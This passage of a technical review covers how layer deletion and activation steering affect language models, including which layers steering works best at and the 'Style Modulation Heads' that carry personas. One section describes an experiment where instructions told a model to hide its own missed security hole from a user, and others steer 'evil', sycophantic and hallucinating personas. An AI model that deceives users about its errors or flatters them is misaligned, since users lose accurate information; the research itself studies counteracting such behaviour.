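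The evidence for prediction ensembling comes from individual neurons, the units inside an MLP. An active neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, and multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens the neuron favours. Most neurons have no clear preference, but "prediction neurons" strongly raise the scores of a few tokens and "suppression neurons" strongly lower them. Across 16 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the middle layers and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. The logit-lens readout approaches the final output fastest in the layers where prediction neurons are becoming more common.

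Lad and colleagues also tested whether such neurons work as a group. They trained probes on the activity of 32 prediction and suppression neurons in GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing". Probes that combined several neurons did better than any single neuron, and sometimes better than the model itself. The comparison with the model is not quite fair, because each probe was trained for one yes-or-no task, while the model has to choose among about 50,000 tokens. The gain from combining neurons is more useful, since it suggests that the information is spread over many of them. If so, removing one layer would remove only part of that information.

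**Residual sharpening.** In the last layers, prediction neurons become rarer and suppression neurons outnumber them. MLP outputs also grow larger, so each layer changes the hidden state more. Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers with each layer repeated once, in an order such as 5-5-6-6-7-7. Repeating layers in the second half of the model lowered the entropy of the output, and repeating those at 80–90% depth also improved benchmark scores. The benchmark gain matters because a model can become more confident, which lowers entropy, while still being wrong.

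The neuron counts vary considerably between model families. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, which is five to eight times the density in GPT-2. Lad and colleagues do not explain such differences. They say that the borders between stages are approximate, that a single layer may belong to several stages, and that individual tokens may take different paths from the average. Someone who wants to change a reply's tone or facts can therefore use the stages to decide where to try first, but not to find an exact layer number.

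### What pruning leaves intact

Deleting layers also has practical uses because it makes a model smaller and faster. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024) are among the early studies of how much can be removed from a trained model. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites both, along with work by Lad and colleagues, as evidence that layers can often be skipped, folded or merged with limited effect on many tasks.

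Zhang and colleagues cite Csordás, Manning and Potts's *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) for the point that making a model deeper does not necessarily make it better at combining features or reasoning in several steps. If that is right, a 48-layer model may do in many small steps what a shallower model does in fewer, so removing any one step would do less damage. That would not mean the model could lose all of them at once, and it is little help in predicting which tasks suffer when some are removed.

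*Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) found that deleting or inserting layers reduced models' scores to zero on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval, a test of writing short programs. Scores of zero can't show which layers matter more, so the researchers compared deletions in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC. Removing early layers caused the largest drops, and the researchers chose to add new knowledge in the first half of the stack.

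The contrast between the two kinds of test has at least three possible causes. First, a model that guesses at random still scores about 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, but would score close to zero on problems where it must produce the number itself. Second, a multiple-choice answer takes one decision, while a program or worked solution takes dozens, and one error can ruin the rest. Third, GSM8K and HumanEval both require more reasoning than a typical knowledge question.

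The comparison in *Llama SLayer 8B* can't separate these causes, because the tests where scores collapsed differ in all three respects from those where scores held up. Free-text trivia would help, since the model has to write the answer but needs little reasoning. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the J-space in Claude Sonnet 4.5, performance held up on multiple-choice knowledge questions but got much worse on free-text trivia. They removed a small set of directions and left every layer in place, so the result doesn't carry over directly to pruned models. Still, it suggests that it's risky to infer from a good MMLU score that a pruned model can state the same facts without seeing the answer options.

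### Do middle layers matter more for reasoning?

Zhang and colleagues argue that reasoning depends especially on a stage in a model's interior layers, which seems to conflict with the robustness of middle layers. They studied five models with public weights, from Qwen3-4B to Gemma3-12B. Removing the attention heads they assign to reasoning did more damage than removing heads at random.

To choose the heads, the researchers recorded the size of each head's output for every token the model generated while solving GSM8K problems. For each pair of heads, they then estimated how much of the information that carries over to the next step is available only from both heads together, and how much is available from either one alone. For example, if the next step depends on whether exactly one of the two heads is active, predicting it requires information from both. Heads with a lot of this joint information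 count as "composition-oriented", and heads whose information mostly duplicates that of others count as "preservation-oriented".

In Qwen3-8B, composition-oriented heads were concentrated in the middle layers, and preservation-oriented heads were more common towards both ends. The composition-oriented region begins earlier in Qwen3-4B and is broader in Qwen3-14B. Zhang and colleagues ranked the heads on just ten questions, and their method is rather indirect because it uses only the size of a head's output and ignores what the head adds.

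A separate experiment offers some evidence that this region helps with reasoning. The researchers wrote short word sequences that follow abstract patterns, such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which both follow the pattern ABBA. They trained a probe on what each layer adds for sequences from one vocabulary and tested it on sequences from the other. The probe recognised the patterns best in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. The middle layers therefore seem to add information about how words relate to each other, regardless of which words they are.

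Zhang and colleagues disabled progressively more heads in Gemma3-12B, excluding the first and last layers from the test. Accuracy on GSM8K fell most when they started with the composition-oriented heads, less when they removed heads in random order, and least when they started with the preservation-oriented heads. In another experiment they skipped whole layers and measured how much the contributions of later layers changed, but they did not score the answers.

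| Study | What it removes | How it measures damage | Where damage is greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lad and colleagues | One whole layer | Next-token predictions on general text | First and last layers |
| *Llama SLayer 8B* | Whole layers | Multiple-choice tests | Shallow layers |
| Zhang and colleagues, heads | A growing set of heads, never from the first or last layer | Final answers to mathematics problems | Composition-oriented heads, concentrated in the middle |
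| Zhang and colleagues, layers | One whole layer | Change in what later layers add | Middle layers |

The head experiment is compatible with Lad and colleagues' results. It leaves out the two layers where they found the worst damage, so it can't show that the middle matters more than the ends. It also removes many heads across many layers at once. If several routes through the middle lead to the same prediction, a model can lose any one of them and still make that prediction, but fail when it loses most of them. The ranking compares kinds of head, not depths, so a preservation-oriented head in a middle layer would be among the less damaging to remove. The tasks also differ, as the worked arithmetic answer illustrates, since GSM8K counts only whether the final number is right.

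In the layer experiment, Zhang and colleagues found that removing middle layers changed later layers' contributions more than removing outer ones. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that deleting the first layer ruins a model's predictions, since one would expect that deletion to change later layers' contributions drastically too. Their models are newer than GPT-2 and Pythia, and most are larger, which may be part of the explanation. Later layers may also change what they add to make up for a missing middle layer, in which case the answer could stay the same despite large changes inside the model. Scoring GSM8K answers after each single-layer deletion in the same Qwen3 model would show whether the layers whose removal causes the largest internal changes are also the ones the answer depends on.

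## Why does the same steering push break coherence at one depth and do little at another?

Deleting a layer removes its contribution from the residual stream, whereas steering adds a vector that the model did not compute, and all later layers then process the altered state. The same vector at the same strength can turn a reply into gibberish when added at one layer and barely change the wording when added at another. Both the number of layers left to process the change and the size of the vector relative to the residual stream vary with depth.

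### How later layers transform a push

Suppose a researcher adds a small vector v after layer ℓ of a model with L layers. To a first approximation, the final state at that token position shifts by

shift ≈ (I + A_L) … (I + A_ℓ+1) v

Here I is the identity matrix, which stands for the part of the state that a layer passes on unchanged. A_k is the Jacobian of what layer k adds. The whole product is the downstream Jacobian. With only two layers left, it multiplies out to

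(I + A_2)(I + A_1) v = v + A_1 v + A_2 v + A_2 A_1 v

A push followed by two layers produces four terms: the push itself, each layer's response to the push, and the second layer's response to the first layer's response. Each additional layer doubles the number of terms. A push at layer 5 of 28 therefore produces more than eight million terms, most of them presumably tiny, while a push at layer 27 produces two.

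The first term is the same wherever the researcher adds v. If later layers didn't respond to the push, steering at layer 5 and at layer 27 would have the same effect on the output, so the whole difference comes from how later layers respond, which can strengthen or weaken the push. If each of the 23 layers after layer 5 strengthened the push by 5%, its length would grow to about 3.1 times the original, and if each weakened it by 5%, its length would shrink to 31% of the original. After layer 27, the one remaining layer would change the length by only 5% either way.

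This approximation works only for small pushes. A large push can change which neurons are active and which tokens the heads attend to, so doubling the strength may more than double the effect.

Attention also spreads a push across token positions. Researchers usually add the vector at every token, and attention heads in later layers then copy information from all those altered positions. A push after the last layer can affect only the token predicted at that position, because no heads follow it.

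### How large is a vector of length 5?

A steering vector of length 5 is 50% as long as a state of length 10, but only 5% as long as a state of length 100. Layers normalise the state before using it, which removes most of the information about its length, so the vector affects them mainly by changing the state's direction. A vector at right angles to the state turns the shorter state by about 27 degrees and the longer one by about 3 degrees. States usually grow longer with depth because layers keep adding to them, so a vector of fixed length tends to disturb the state much more in early layers than in late ones.

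A steering push near the model's final layer acts almost directly on the token scores. The odds between two tokens are e raised to the difference of their scores, so adding 2 to one token's score multiplies its odds relative to every other token by e², or about 7.4. Suppose late steering favours the word "joy", and the odds against "joy" are 1,000 to 1 at every position in a 100-token reply.

| Added to the score of "joy" | Odds against "joy" | Expected intrusions in 100 tokens |
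|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 135 to 1 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 18 to 1 | 5 |
| 7 | about even | 52 |

In this toy case, a boost of 2 does almost nothing, while a boost of 7 ruins the text by inserting the favoured word where it doesn't fit. An early push has a less predictable effect because it passes through many layers before reaching the scores.

### Steering the language of a reply

*CLaS-Bench* (2026), a test of steering methods, measures how well a vector can make a model answer in a different language from the question. It contains 70 open-ended questions in 32 languages, with translations that native speakers corrected. The simplest method finds each vector by difference-in-means, using 10 million tokens of text per language. *CLaS-Bench* then rescales the vector to length 1, so a strength of 5 adds a vector of length 5, whatever the layer.

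A classifier checks whether each reply is in the target language, and a judge model scores its relevance and coherence, ignoring the language. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two. If 90% of replies are in the right language but the judge's score is only 10%, the final score is 18%, so a method can't do well by producing nonsense in the target language.

In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, a steering strength of 1 was enough to score over 80% in early layers. Later layers needed progressively stronger pushes, and a strength of 5 worked best around layer 20, where the average score was 84.5%. Strong pushes in early layers severely degraded coherence, but replies stayed relevant after equally strong pushes in late layers.

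*CLaS-Bench* interprets this as a sign that late layers hold language in a more self-contained form, which steering can change without disturbing other abilities. A simpler explanation is that the states may be longer in later layers. If the state at layer 20 is five times as long as in the early layers, a strength of 5 there is as large relative to the state as a strength of 1 in an early layer, and a strength of 5 in an early layer is too much. The two explanations could both be partly right, and *CLaS-Bench* doesn't report the state lengths that would help to tell them apart.

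The language vectors differ most from each other in late layers (22–32), and neurons specific to one language cluster in layers 24–28. Yet the smallest effective pushes were in early layers, where these differences are much weaker. That fits the formula above, since an early push can change what many later layers contribute.

The second model in the benchmark, Aya-Expanse-8B, doesn't fit the pattern. With the same kind of vector applied at layer 4 and a strength of 10, 80.7% of its replies were in the target language, and relevance was 92.1%. The text stayed usable even though the push was twice as long as the one used in Llama and came at a much earlier layer. Longer early states in Aya would explain this, but the published scores aren't enough to tell whether it has them.

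### Honesty and compassion in the same middle layers

In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered properties closer to tone and factual content than output language is. They gave models hostile standing instructions and tried to cancel the effect with a steering vector.

In the honesty test, the instructions told the model that it had made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and should deflect when the affected user asked about it. The judge compared each reply with the true account and counted omissions as dishonesty. In the compassion test, users wrote about emotional difficulties and the instructions asked for dismissive replies. A separate score from 0 to 100 measured coherence.

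Herbster and colleagues compared three ways of steering, which differ in how far they move each token's state along the honest or compassionate direction:

- The fixed method adds the same vector at every token.
- The target method moves only the tokens that fall on the wrong side of a boundary, and places them at a set point on the right side.
- The mirror method also moves only those tokens, but moves them further the deeper they are on the wrong side.

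If the boundary is at 0 and three tokens lie at −3, −0.5 and 2, a mirror reflection moves them to 3, 0.5 and 2. A fixed push of 6 moves them to 3, 5.5 and 8. It corrects the worst token equally well but also moves the token at 2, which needed no correction. The experiments used stronger settings than this reflection, which move tokens past their mirror images.

The sweep covered all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B and was repeated on Qwen3.6-27B, which has 64. Each pair of numbers below gives the trait score first, then coherence.

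| Model and trait | Best layer | Good instructions | Hostile instructions | Fixed | Target | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 26 | 93 / 95 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
| Llama, compassion | 29 | 81 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 32 | 94 / 95 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 32 | 83 / 95 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

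The best layers are at 33% and 36% depth in Llama and 50% in Qwen, so the best relative depth in one model can't be assumed to work in another. The high coherence scores partly reflect the selection rule, because the researchers accepted only settings that kept at least 90% of normal coherence. But a check without the judge supports the Llama peaks. The steered replies were most similar to replies under good instructions when the researchers steered at layers 23–26 for honesty and around layer 29 for compassion.

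Compassion mostly affects a reply's tone, while honesty here affects which claims it contains. The best layers for steering them are only three apart in Llama and identical in Qwen, so in these tests changes of tone and content work best at similar depths. The honesty test concerns facts stated in the prompt, so it doesn't show where a model recalls facts about the world.

### Why coherence fell in deeper layers this time

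With the fixed method, coherence in the compassion test fell severely beyond layer 30 of Llama at high strength, whereas deeper layers in *CLaS-Bench* tolerated strong pushes. The two studies define strength differently. Herbster and colleagues multiply it by the gap between the average good and average bad state at that layer. If the gap is 2 at one layer and 8 at a deeper one, a strength of 4 adds a vector of length 8 at the first and 32 at the second. In *CLaS-Bench*, the same setting would add a vector of length 4 at both.

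Much of the damage probably comes from the size of the push, since the two selective methods worked over a wider range of layers and strengths. At high strength, the fixed method lengthened compassionate replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. Steering a few heads instead of the whole state can also limit such side effects.

Steering can make a model's answers less accurate even when its prose stays readable, so coherence scores alone can miss the damage. At its chosen setting for honesty, the fixed method lowered accuracy on MMLU from 82.2% to about 69%, although coherence on the honesty test was still 89. The target method lowered accuracy to 65.8%, because many ordinary tokens in Llama fall on the "dishonest" side of the boundary and the method moved them too. The mirror method kept accuracy at 78.9%.

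The experiments also show how much of the effect depends on attention. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the reply tokens, not the prompt, Llama's honesty score under the fixed method fell from 75 to 38, and its compassion score from 78 to 62. They suggest that steering the prompt tokens weakens the hostile instructions before the model starts its reply. A push after the last layer can't do this because no later attention head reads the altered prompt states.

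That may be one reason why the last layers responded poorly for both traits. Another is that compassion has no single token that a late push could favour throughout a reply. The earliest layers also responded poorly, which the number of remaining layers alone would not predict. At that depth, the model may not yet have extracted the meaning of the instructions from the text, so the push has little to correct.

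### Vectors trained for one layer

In these experiments the researchers chose the steering strength, but Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) set it through training in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They started with a vector of zeros at one layer and adjusted it by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems while keeping the rest of the model frozen. They repeated this for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B (layers 0 to 27) and of Llama-3.1-8B.

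| Setting in Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mean accuracy on six mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| No vector | 14.3% |
| Vector at layer 0 | 35.1% |
| Vector at layer 16 (the best) | 40.1% |
| Vector at layer 23 | 20.9% |
| Vector at layer 26 (next to last) | 36.9% |
| Vector at layer 27 (last) | 29.4% |
| Training the whole model | 43.8% |

A constant push at the first layer achieves about 70% of the gain from training the whole model. A model could hardly solve a third of these problems if its grammar had collapsed. Sinii and colleagues trace the dip at layers 23 and 24 to the normalisation at the entrance of layer 25, so a layer can be a bad place to steer even when nearby layers work well.

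They also tracked how each push changed as it moved through the model. In the layer after the push, the shift pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8 to the average shift. In Qwen, this agreement then faded but stayed above 0.3, and rose again towards the end. The shift soon became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained for the layers it was passing through, so an early push doesn't simply turn into the push a later layer would have needed.

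Perpendicular vectors can still produce the same behaviour, so Sinii and colleagues trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15 that had to be perpendicular to the originals. Neither performed as well. Different layers seem to improve the answers in partly different ways, but most have similar effects at the output. There, the average shifts from layers 0 to 26 had cosine similarities of at least 0.75 with each other, while the last layer's shift had a similarity of about 0.21 to the rest.

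The last-layer vector works mostly by changing the first word. It makes "To" more likely in Qwen and "Step" more likely in Llama. The model adds the vector at every token, but the probabilities change most at the start of the reply, where these words are already plausible. If "To" has a 30% chance as the opening word, adding 2 to its score raises that to 76%. In the middle of a sentence, where its chance might be one in a million, the same addition raises it only to about seven in a million.

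Sinii and colleagues tested whether the word itself mattered by adding "To" to the end of each prompt and running Qwen without the vector. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three-quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, adding "Step" beat the vector when the model always took its most probable token, perhaps because the vector also disturbs later words. A change in the last layer can therefore affect whether the answer is right, because it can change the opening word, which the model then uses to generate the rest of the solution.

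A vector at the next-to-last layer passes through one more block and has a somewhat larger effect. It also favours "To", but it promotes words about the process ("calculations" instead of "solution") and structural tokens, such as line breaks and the marks that open a Python comment. Sinii and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from ending its solution too soon. Most of the extra effect passes through the last block's MLP. When the researchers let the vector bypass that block's attention, more than half of the gain remained in Qwen and about 70% in Llama. Middle-layer vectors gave the best results, but the researchers found their mechanism much harder to identify.

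### When a model recovers while the push continues

The formula for a push describes one pass through the layers, but a reply takes hundreds. At each pass the model also processes the text it has already written, which gives it a chance to detect an error. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* tested this by steering models towards subjects unrelated to the question. In one example, Llama-3.3-70B was asked to explain how to calculate probability while being steered towards human body positions. It began with standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability. The push was still active during this second attempt, which contained a stray reference to optics.

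Such successful restarts are rare, occurring in 3.8% of 4,877 steered replies from Llama-3.3-70B and in fewer than 1% from each of four smaller models. The researchers found none in 7,892 trials without steering. They tuned the steering strength for each subject so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. In a separate sweep, recovery was most common slightly below that strength, and stronger pushes led to repetition from which the model did not recover.

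Two further experiments separate detecting the problem from staying on topic afterwards. In the first, an unsteered model continued from the off-topic opening of a steered reply. It restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts succeeded. In comparable steered runs, the model restarted in 2–3% of cases, and about half of the restarts succeeded. The off-topic text alone can therefore prompt a restart, and the push mainly makes restarts rarer and less likely to succeed.

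The second experiment scored the relevance of steered text in three conditions. Text with no opening before it scored 8.7, text following an on-topic passage from an unsteered run scored 30.4, and text following the model's own correction scored 54.5. Recent on-topic words account for roughly half of the improvement, and the researchers don't know what accounts for the rest. An explicit correction may simply be better context than an ordinary passage.

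Steering at an earlier layer leaves more layers in which the model could counteract the push, so it might make recovery more likely. In Llama-3.3-70B, 47 layers remained after the one where the researchers steered. In Gemma-2-27B, recovery was more common at the shallower of the two layers they tried, but they chose the layer by that result and did not set out to test the idea. The effects of model size and steering depth are also hard to separate, because the largest model, which recovered most often, was steered at the smallest relative depth (41%, compared with 48–62% in the others). A proper test would be to steer one model at many layers while keeping the first attempts equally bad.

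### Does early steering corrupt grammar and late steering harm fluency?

People who steer models often use a rule of thumb that is much stronger than the evidence supports: a push in early layers corrupts grammar, and a push in late layers harms fluency. The rule sounds plausible because early layers process the forms of words and late layers determine the output.

Strong early pushes broke coherence in Llama-3.1-8B, but weak ones worked well in the same layers. Aya stayed coherent under a strong push at layer 4, and a trained vector at layer 0 more than doubled Qwen's accuracy in mathematics. The late half of the rule is no better supported. With the fixed method, coherence in Llama-3.3-70B collapsed with depth, but the decline began just past layer 30 of 80, before the late layers. In *CLaS-Bench*, late layers were the safe ones to steer. These studies provide no support for a contrast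 between grammar and fluency, because their judges combine both in a single score.

A fair test of the rule would give the push the same relative size at every layer:

r = |αv| / |h|

The vertical bars stand for length. If v has length 2 and r is 10%, the strength α should be 0.5 where the state has length 10, and 5 where it has length 100. If early layers still lost coherence sooner at equal r, the likely cause would be how later layers react to the push. If the difference disappeared, it would mostly have come from adding a vector of the same length to states of very different lengths.

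None of these four studies scales strength this way, so the question remains open. I don't read the scores as showing that relative size explains everything, because later layers may amplify one direction while another of the same length has no effect on them.

Researchers can allow for this by adjusting the strength at each layer until the trait scores match, then comparing coherence. *CLaS-Bench* comes close to this in Llama-3.1-8B, where strengths of 1 in early layers and 5 at layer 20 both scored above 80%. Early steering did nearly as well as late steering when the strength was adjusted to the layer. The best layer may still differ from prompt to prompt, which an average over 70 questions would hide.

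## Where are tone and persona set?

To find the layer where a reply gets its tone, researchers first need a direction in the model's hidden states that represents that tone. Konen and colleagues (2024) computed such directions, which they called style vectors, from a model's states while it read texts in a particular style. They then added a style vector to the hidden layers while the model wrote. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen and colleagues instead used the model's own replies, taking the difference between its mean states when it replied under opposing instructions (difference-in-means).

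According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues then chose a layer for steering by testing every fourth layer and recommending the most effective one. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, that was layer 20 for most traits and layer 16 for hallucination. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32, it was layer 16 for every trait. This kind of search shows where steering works, but the model may normally produce the trait in a different layer. The search can also miss a more effective layer between two of those tested.

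### One attention layer for six personas

Izawa and colleagues looked for where the trait arises, using the same two models and six personas. Three concern safety (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) and three concern personality (humorous, passionate and "loser"). Some involve more than tone. A passionate reply also frames setbacks as chances to grow, a loser reply presents opportunities as long shots, and a hallucinating reply contains invented facts.

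For each persona, they computed separate vectors at the input and output of every attention part and every MLP. These vectors add up just as the states in the residual stream do. Leaving normalisation aside:

persona vector after attention = persona vector before attention + persona vector of the attention output

Suppose the vector before attention is (2, 0) and attention adds (0, 6). The new vector is (2, 6), and its cosine similarity to the old one is 2/√40, or about 0.32. If the next layer adds (1, 1), the vector becomes (3, 7), which has a similarity of 0.997 to (2, 6). One large contribution can therefore change the vector's direction sharply, after which smaller ones barely change it.

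In both Qwen and Llama, the persona direction changed gradually through the early layers, turned abruptly when one attention sublayer added its output, and then stayed stable up to the final layer. The turn came at layer 20 in Qwen (71% of the way through the model) and layer 14 in Llama (44%), and the pattern was the same for all six personas. Before the turn, the outputs of neighbouring attention and MLP sublayers pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. Afterwards, they were mostly perpendicular.

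An abrupt turn in a persona direction might reflect a general change in how the model processes text. To check, Izawa and colleagues averaged the states from replies to 1,000 ordinary questions and looked for similar turns. Llama had none at the layers where its persona directions shifted. Qwen had some structure resembling its persona pattern, but the persona shifts were much sharper and more localised.

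They also tested the layers causally by adding the persona vector to the output of one attention part or one MLP at a time, with neutral instructions in the prompt. Only the attention parts they had already identified raised the trait scores substantially, except that for hallucination in Qwen the most effective layer was 19 instead of 20. Adding the vector to an MLP's output had little effect at any depth.

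### Three heads in each model

The persona vector of an attention output, like the output itself, is a sum with one term per head. Izawa and colleagues define a head contribution score as the dot product of one head's term with the total:

score of head i = (persona vector from head i) · (persona vector of the whole attention output)

If three heads have the terms (3, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0), their total is (3, 0) and they score 9, 3 and −3. The scores always add up to the squared length of the total, which here is 9. The first head's score equals the whole sum because the other two scores cancel. A negative score means that a head's term points against the persona direction.

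In layer 20 of Qwen, heads 3, 5 and 28 scored highest for every persona, as did heads 24, 30 and 32 in layer 14 of Llama. Izawa and colleagues call these *Style Modulation Heads*. A head could score highly just because its output is large, so they repeated the ranking with cosine similarity, which ignores size, and found the same heads.

Steering the three heads individually also raised the trait scores, and heads with higher contribution scores tended to have larger effects. But the most effective head differed between personas. For hallucination in Qwen, the researchers steered a different set, heads 8, 9 and 11 in layer 19.

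### What happens without the heads

In the ablation experiment, the researchers instructed the model to adopt a persona and set the outputs of high-scoring heads to zero at every token of the prompt and reply. In Qwen, they started with heads in layer 20, then also zeroed heads in layers 15 and 19, and trait scores fell sharply. Removing randomly chosen heads caused no such drop, and removing high-scoring heads from layers 24 and 18, where steering had little effect, barely affected the persona. Results in Llama were similar.

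Coherency and MMLU scores stayed stable throughout, and Qwen's instruction-following score held up through the removals in layers 20 and 15. Izawa and colleagues conclude that the heads are specialised for style and separate from the parts that handle knowledge. But removing random heads also left coherency, knowledge and instruction-following intact, so the stable scores are only weak evidence of that separation.

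It's also unclear whether these heads form a style or mainly carry it from the prompt. The experiment used written instructions, which can affect the reply only through attention, so some heads were bound to matter, but surprisingly few did. Steering suggests that the heads do more than pass on instructions, because adding the vector to their output produced the persona even when the prompt asked for a neutral reply. Neither experiment covers the tone a model uses when the prompt doesn't ask for one.

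### Following a written instruction through the layers

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, measured how much an instruction changes a model's states at each layer. They had a model write a reply with an instruction, such as a request to flatter the user, then fed the same reply back in without the instruction and subtracted one set of states from the other, token by token. The difference at a given layer is the instruction's total effect up to that point. To isolate what a single layer adds, they kept the effect from earlier layers but removed the instruction's influence at that layer alone.

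They did this for three traits (evil, sycophancy and hallucination) in Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In each model, layers with almost no effect alternated with more active ones. In eight of the nine combinations of model and trait, the recommended steering layer was either the last layer with a strong contribution or the one right after it. The total effect also began to level off around there.

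This result comes from a different kind of measurement and agrees with the finding that the persona direction settles partway through the layers. The agreement in eight of nine combinations is slightly less impressive than it sounds, because Chen and colleagues never tested Llama-3.2-3B, so Heyman and Vandeputte chose the steering layer themselves for three of the nine.

The effect of an instruction also varies greatly from token to token. It was strongest at sentence boundaries and at points where a reply could turn either flattering or neutral, and close to zero at many other tokens. Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, so Heyman and Vandeputte trained a method that estimates a separate strength for each token from the model's state. They compared it with constant-strength steering at one layer or at all layers. The table shows the average trait score at the coherence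 level that prompting achieved in the same model.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, constant push, difference-in-means | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| One layer, constant push, trained to imitate the prompt | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| One layer, separate strength for each token | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| All layers, constant push, trained | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
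| All layers, separate strength for each token | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength by token helps a lot at a single layer. But the largest gain comes from steering at every layer, and then a constant strength works nearly as well as a varying one. So the best single layer is a convenient place to intervene, but steering there doesn't reproduce everything an instruction does. The all-layer methods also have many more trained parameters, which may account for part of their advantage.

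Adding a constant steering vector at one layer made the hidden states there less like those produced by a real instruction than unsteered states were. The difference between steered and instructed states shrank in later layers, and by layer 26 of Llama-3.2-3B the pattern across tokens had started to resemble the effect of a prompt. The layers after the intervention evidently reshape its effect, so it is hard to say that the tone was "set" at the steered layer.

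This kind of steering seems to work better for tone than for other instructions. Heyman and Vandeputte tried to reproduce the effect of format requests by pushing the states along a single direction, but training barely improved the imitation for several types of request. Prompting still worked better overall on those tasks. Apparently, a request for flattery can work mostly by moving the states in one direction, while some format rules need something more complicated.

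### Five places to push within one layer

Depth is not the only thing that matters about where a researcher steers. Izawa and colleagues compared five sites within the same layer, so the depth stayed fixed while the component changed. They swept the steering strength at each site and recorded the best trait score available at each level of coherency from 80 upward. The average of these scores rates the site. Here are the results for adding humour in Qwen2.5-7B:

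| Where the researchers added the vector | Score |
|---|---|
| Residual stream after the MLP | 17.8 |
| Residual stream after attention | 29.6 |
| Attention output, before it joins the residual stream | 28.9 |
| The three Style Modulation Heads | 60.7 |
| Those heads plus heads that work against the persona | 41.1 |

Steering research usually uses the first site, which gave the worst results here. The last site included opposing heads, on the guess that they might keep a reply coherent by restraining an exaggerated style, but they made the results worse in most conditions.

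The full comparison covered both adding and suppressing each of the six personas, which made twelve conditions per model. Steering only the three heads worked best in 11 of the 12 conditions for Qwen and 9 of the 12 for Llama. In Llama's three exceptions, which all involved adding a safety-related persona, steering the residual stream after attention worked best and steering the heads came second.

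How much the site matters also depends on the persona. On a more conservative version of the score, every site in Qwen reached between 86.0 and 92.8 for passion, but none got above 3.8 for evil. Steering any of the components can evidently make the model enthusiastic while keeping it coherent, but even choosing better heads did not make it both malicious and coherent to a comparable degree.

Izawa and colleagues attribute the advantage of the heads to noise in the residual stream. The stream mixes contributions from all earlier layers, so a vector taken from it probably includes directions unrelated to the persona, and strong steering amplifies those too. This is plausible, and it would explain why the site after the MLP did worst. But they didn't measure the noise, so the comparison is stronger evidence for steering the heads than for their explanation.

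Style and ability are also hard to separate in harmful personas. When Izawa and colleagues amplified the safety-related personas, steering the heads kept perplexity lower than the other methods did, but steering the residual stream sometimes did less damage to MMLU scores and instruction-following. They take this as a sign that harmful replies involve more than style and partly overlap with the processing of facts and instructions.

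### Collapse that knowledge tests miss

One of their examples shows how badly a reply can deteriorate. They had instructed Qwen to be funny and asked it how to recycle household items, then added the humour vector at increasing strength:

| Steering strength | Humour score | Coherency score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

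By a strength of 2.0, the reply consists largely of the word "like". Even at 2.5, the judge still gives it more than half marks for humour, so a trait score alone can make gibberish look like moderately successful steering. Replies steered towards passion stayed coherent much better, and in the example for that persona, a strength of 1.0 lowered coherency only from 94.4 to 91.9. Adding a trait generally caused an earlier and steeper collapse than suppressing one, presumably because suppression moves the model towards its ordinary replies.

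MMLU scores reflected almost none of this. For every persona except hallucination, they fell by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text had already become incoherent. Perplexity had no clear relationship to coherency in Qwen, but it tracked the loss of coherency more closely in Llama. IFEval scores fell only modestly, and too late to serve as a warning.

MMLU accuracy can hold steady when replies become incoherent, probably in large part because a multiple-choice answer takes only one decision. The reverse happened in the honesty experiments by Herbster and colleagues, where a fixed push lowered MMLU accuracy although the replies stayed coherent. MMLU accuracy and coherence therefore have to be measured separately.

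A high coherency score also does not show that the facts in a reply are right. The instructions for Izawa and colleagues' judge mention hallucinations, but they allow a completely incorrect answer to get 100 if it is coherent. Checking whether the answer changes along with the tone therefore requires a separate test.

The judge is at least good at detecting a collapse in coherency. Three people compared pairs of replies and agreed with its ranking 91.7% of the time. Each pair contained one reply scoring above 80 and one scoring between 10 and 30, so this check doesn't show how well the judge distinguishes replies of similar quality.

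### More scattered heads in larger models

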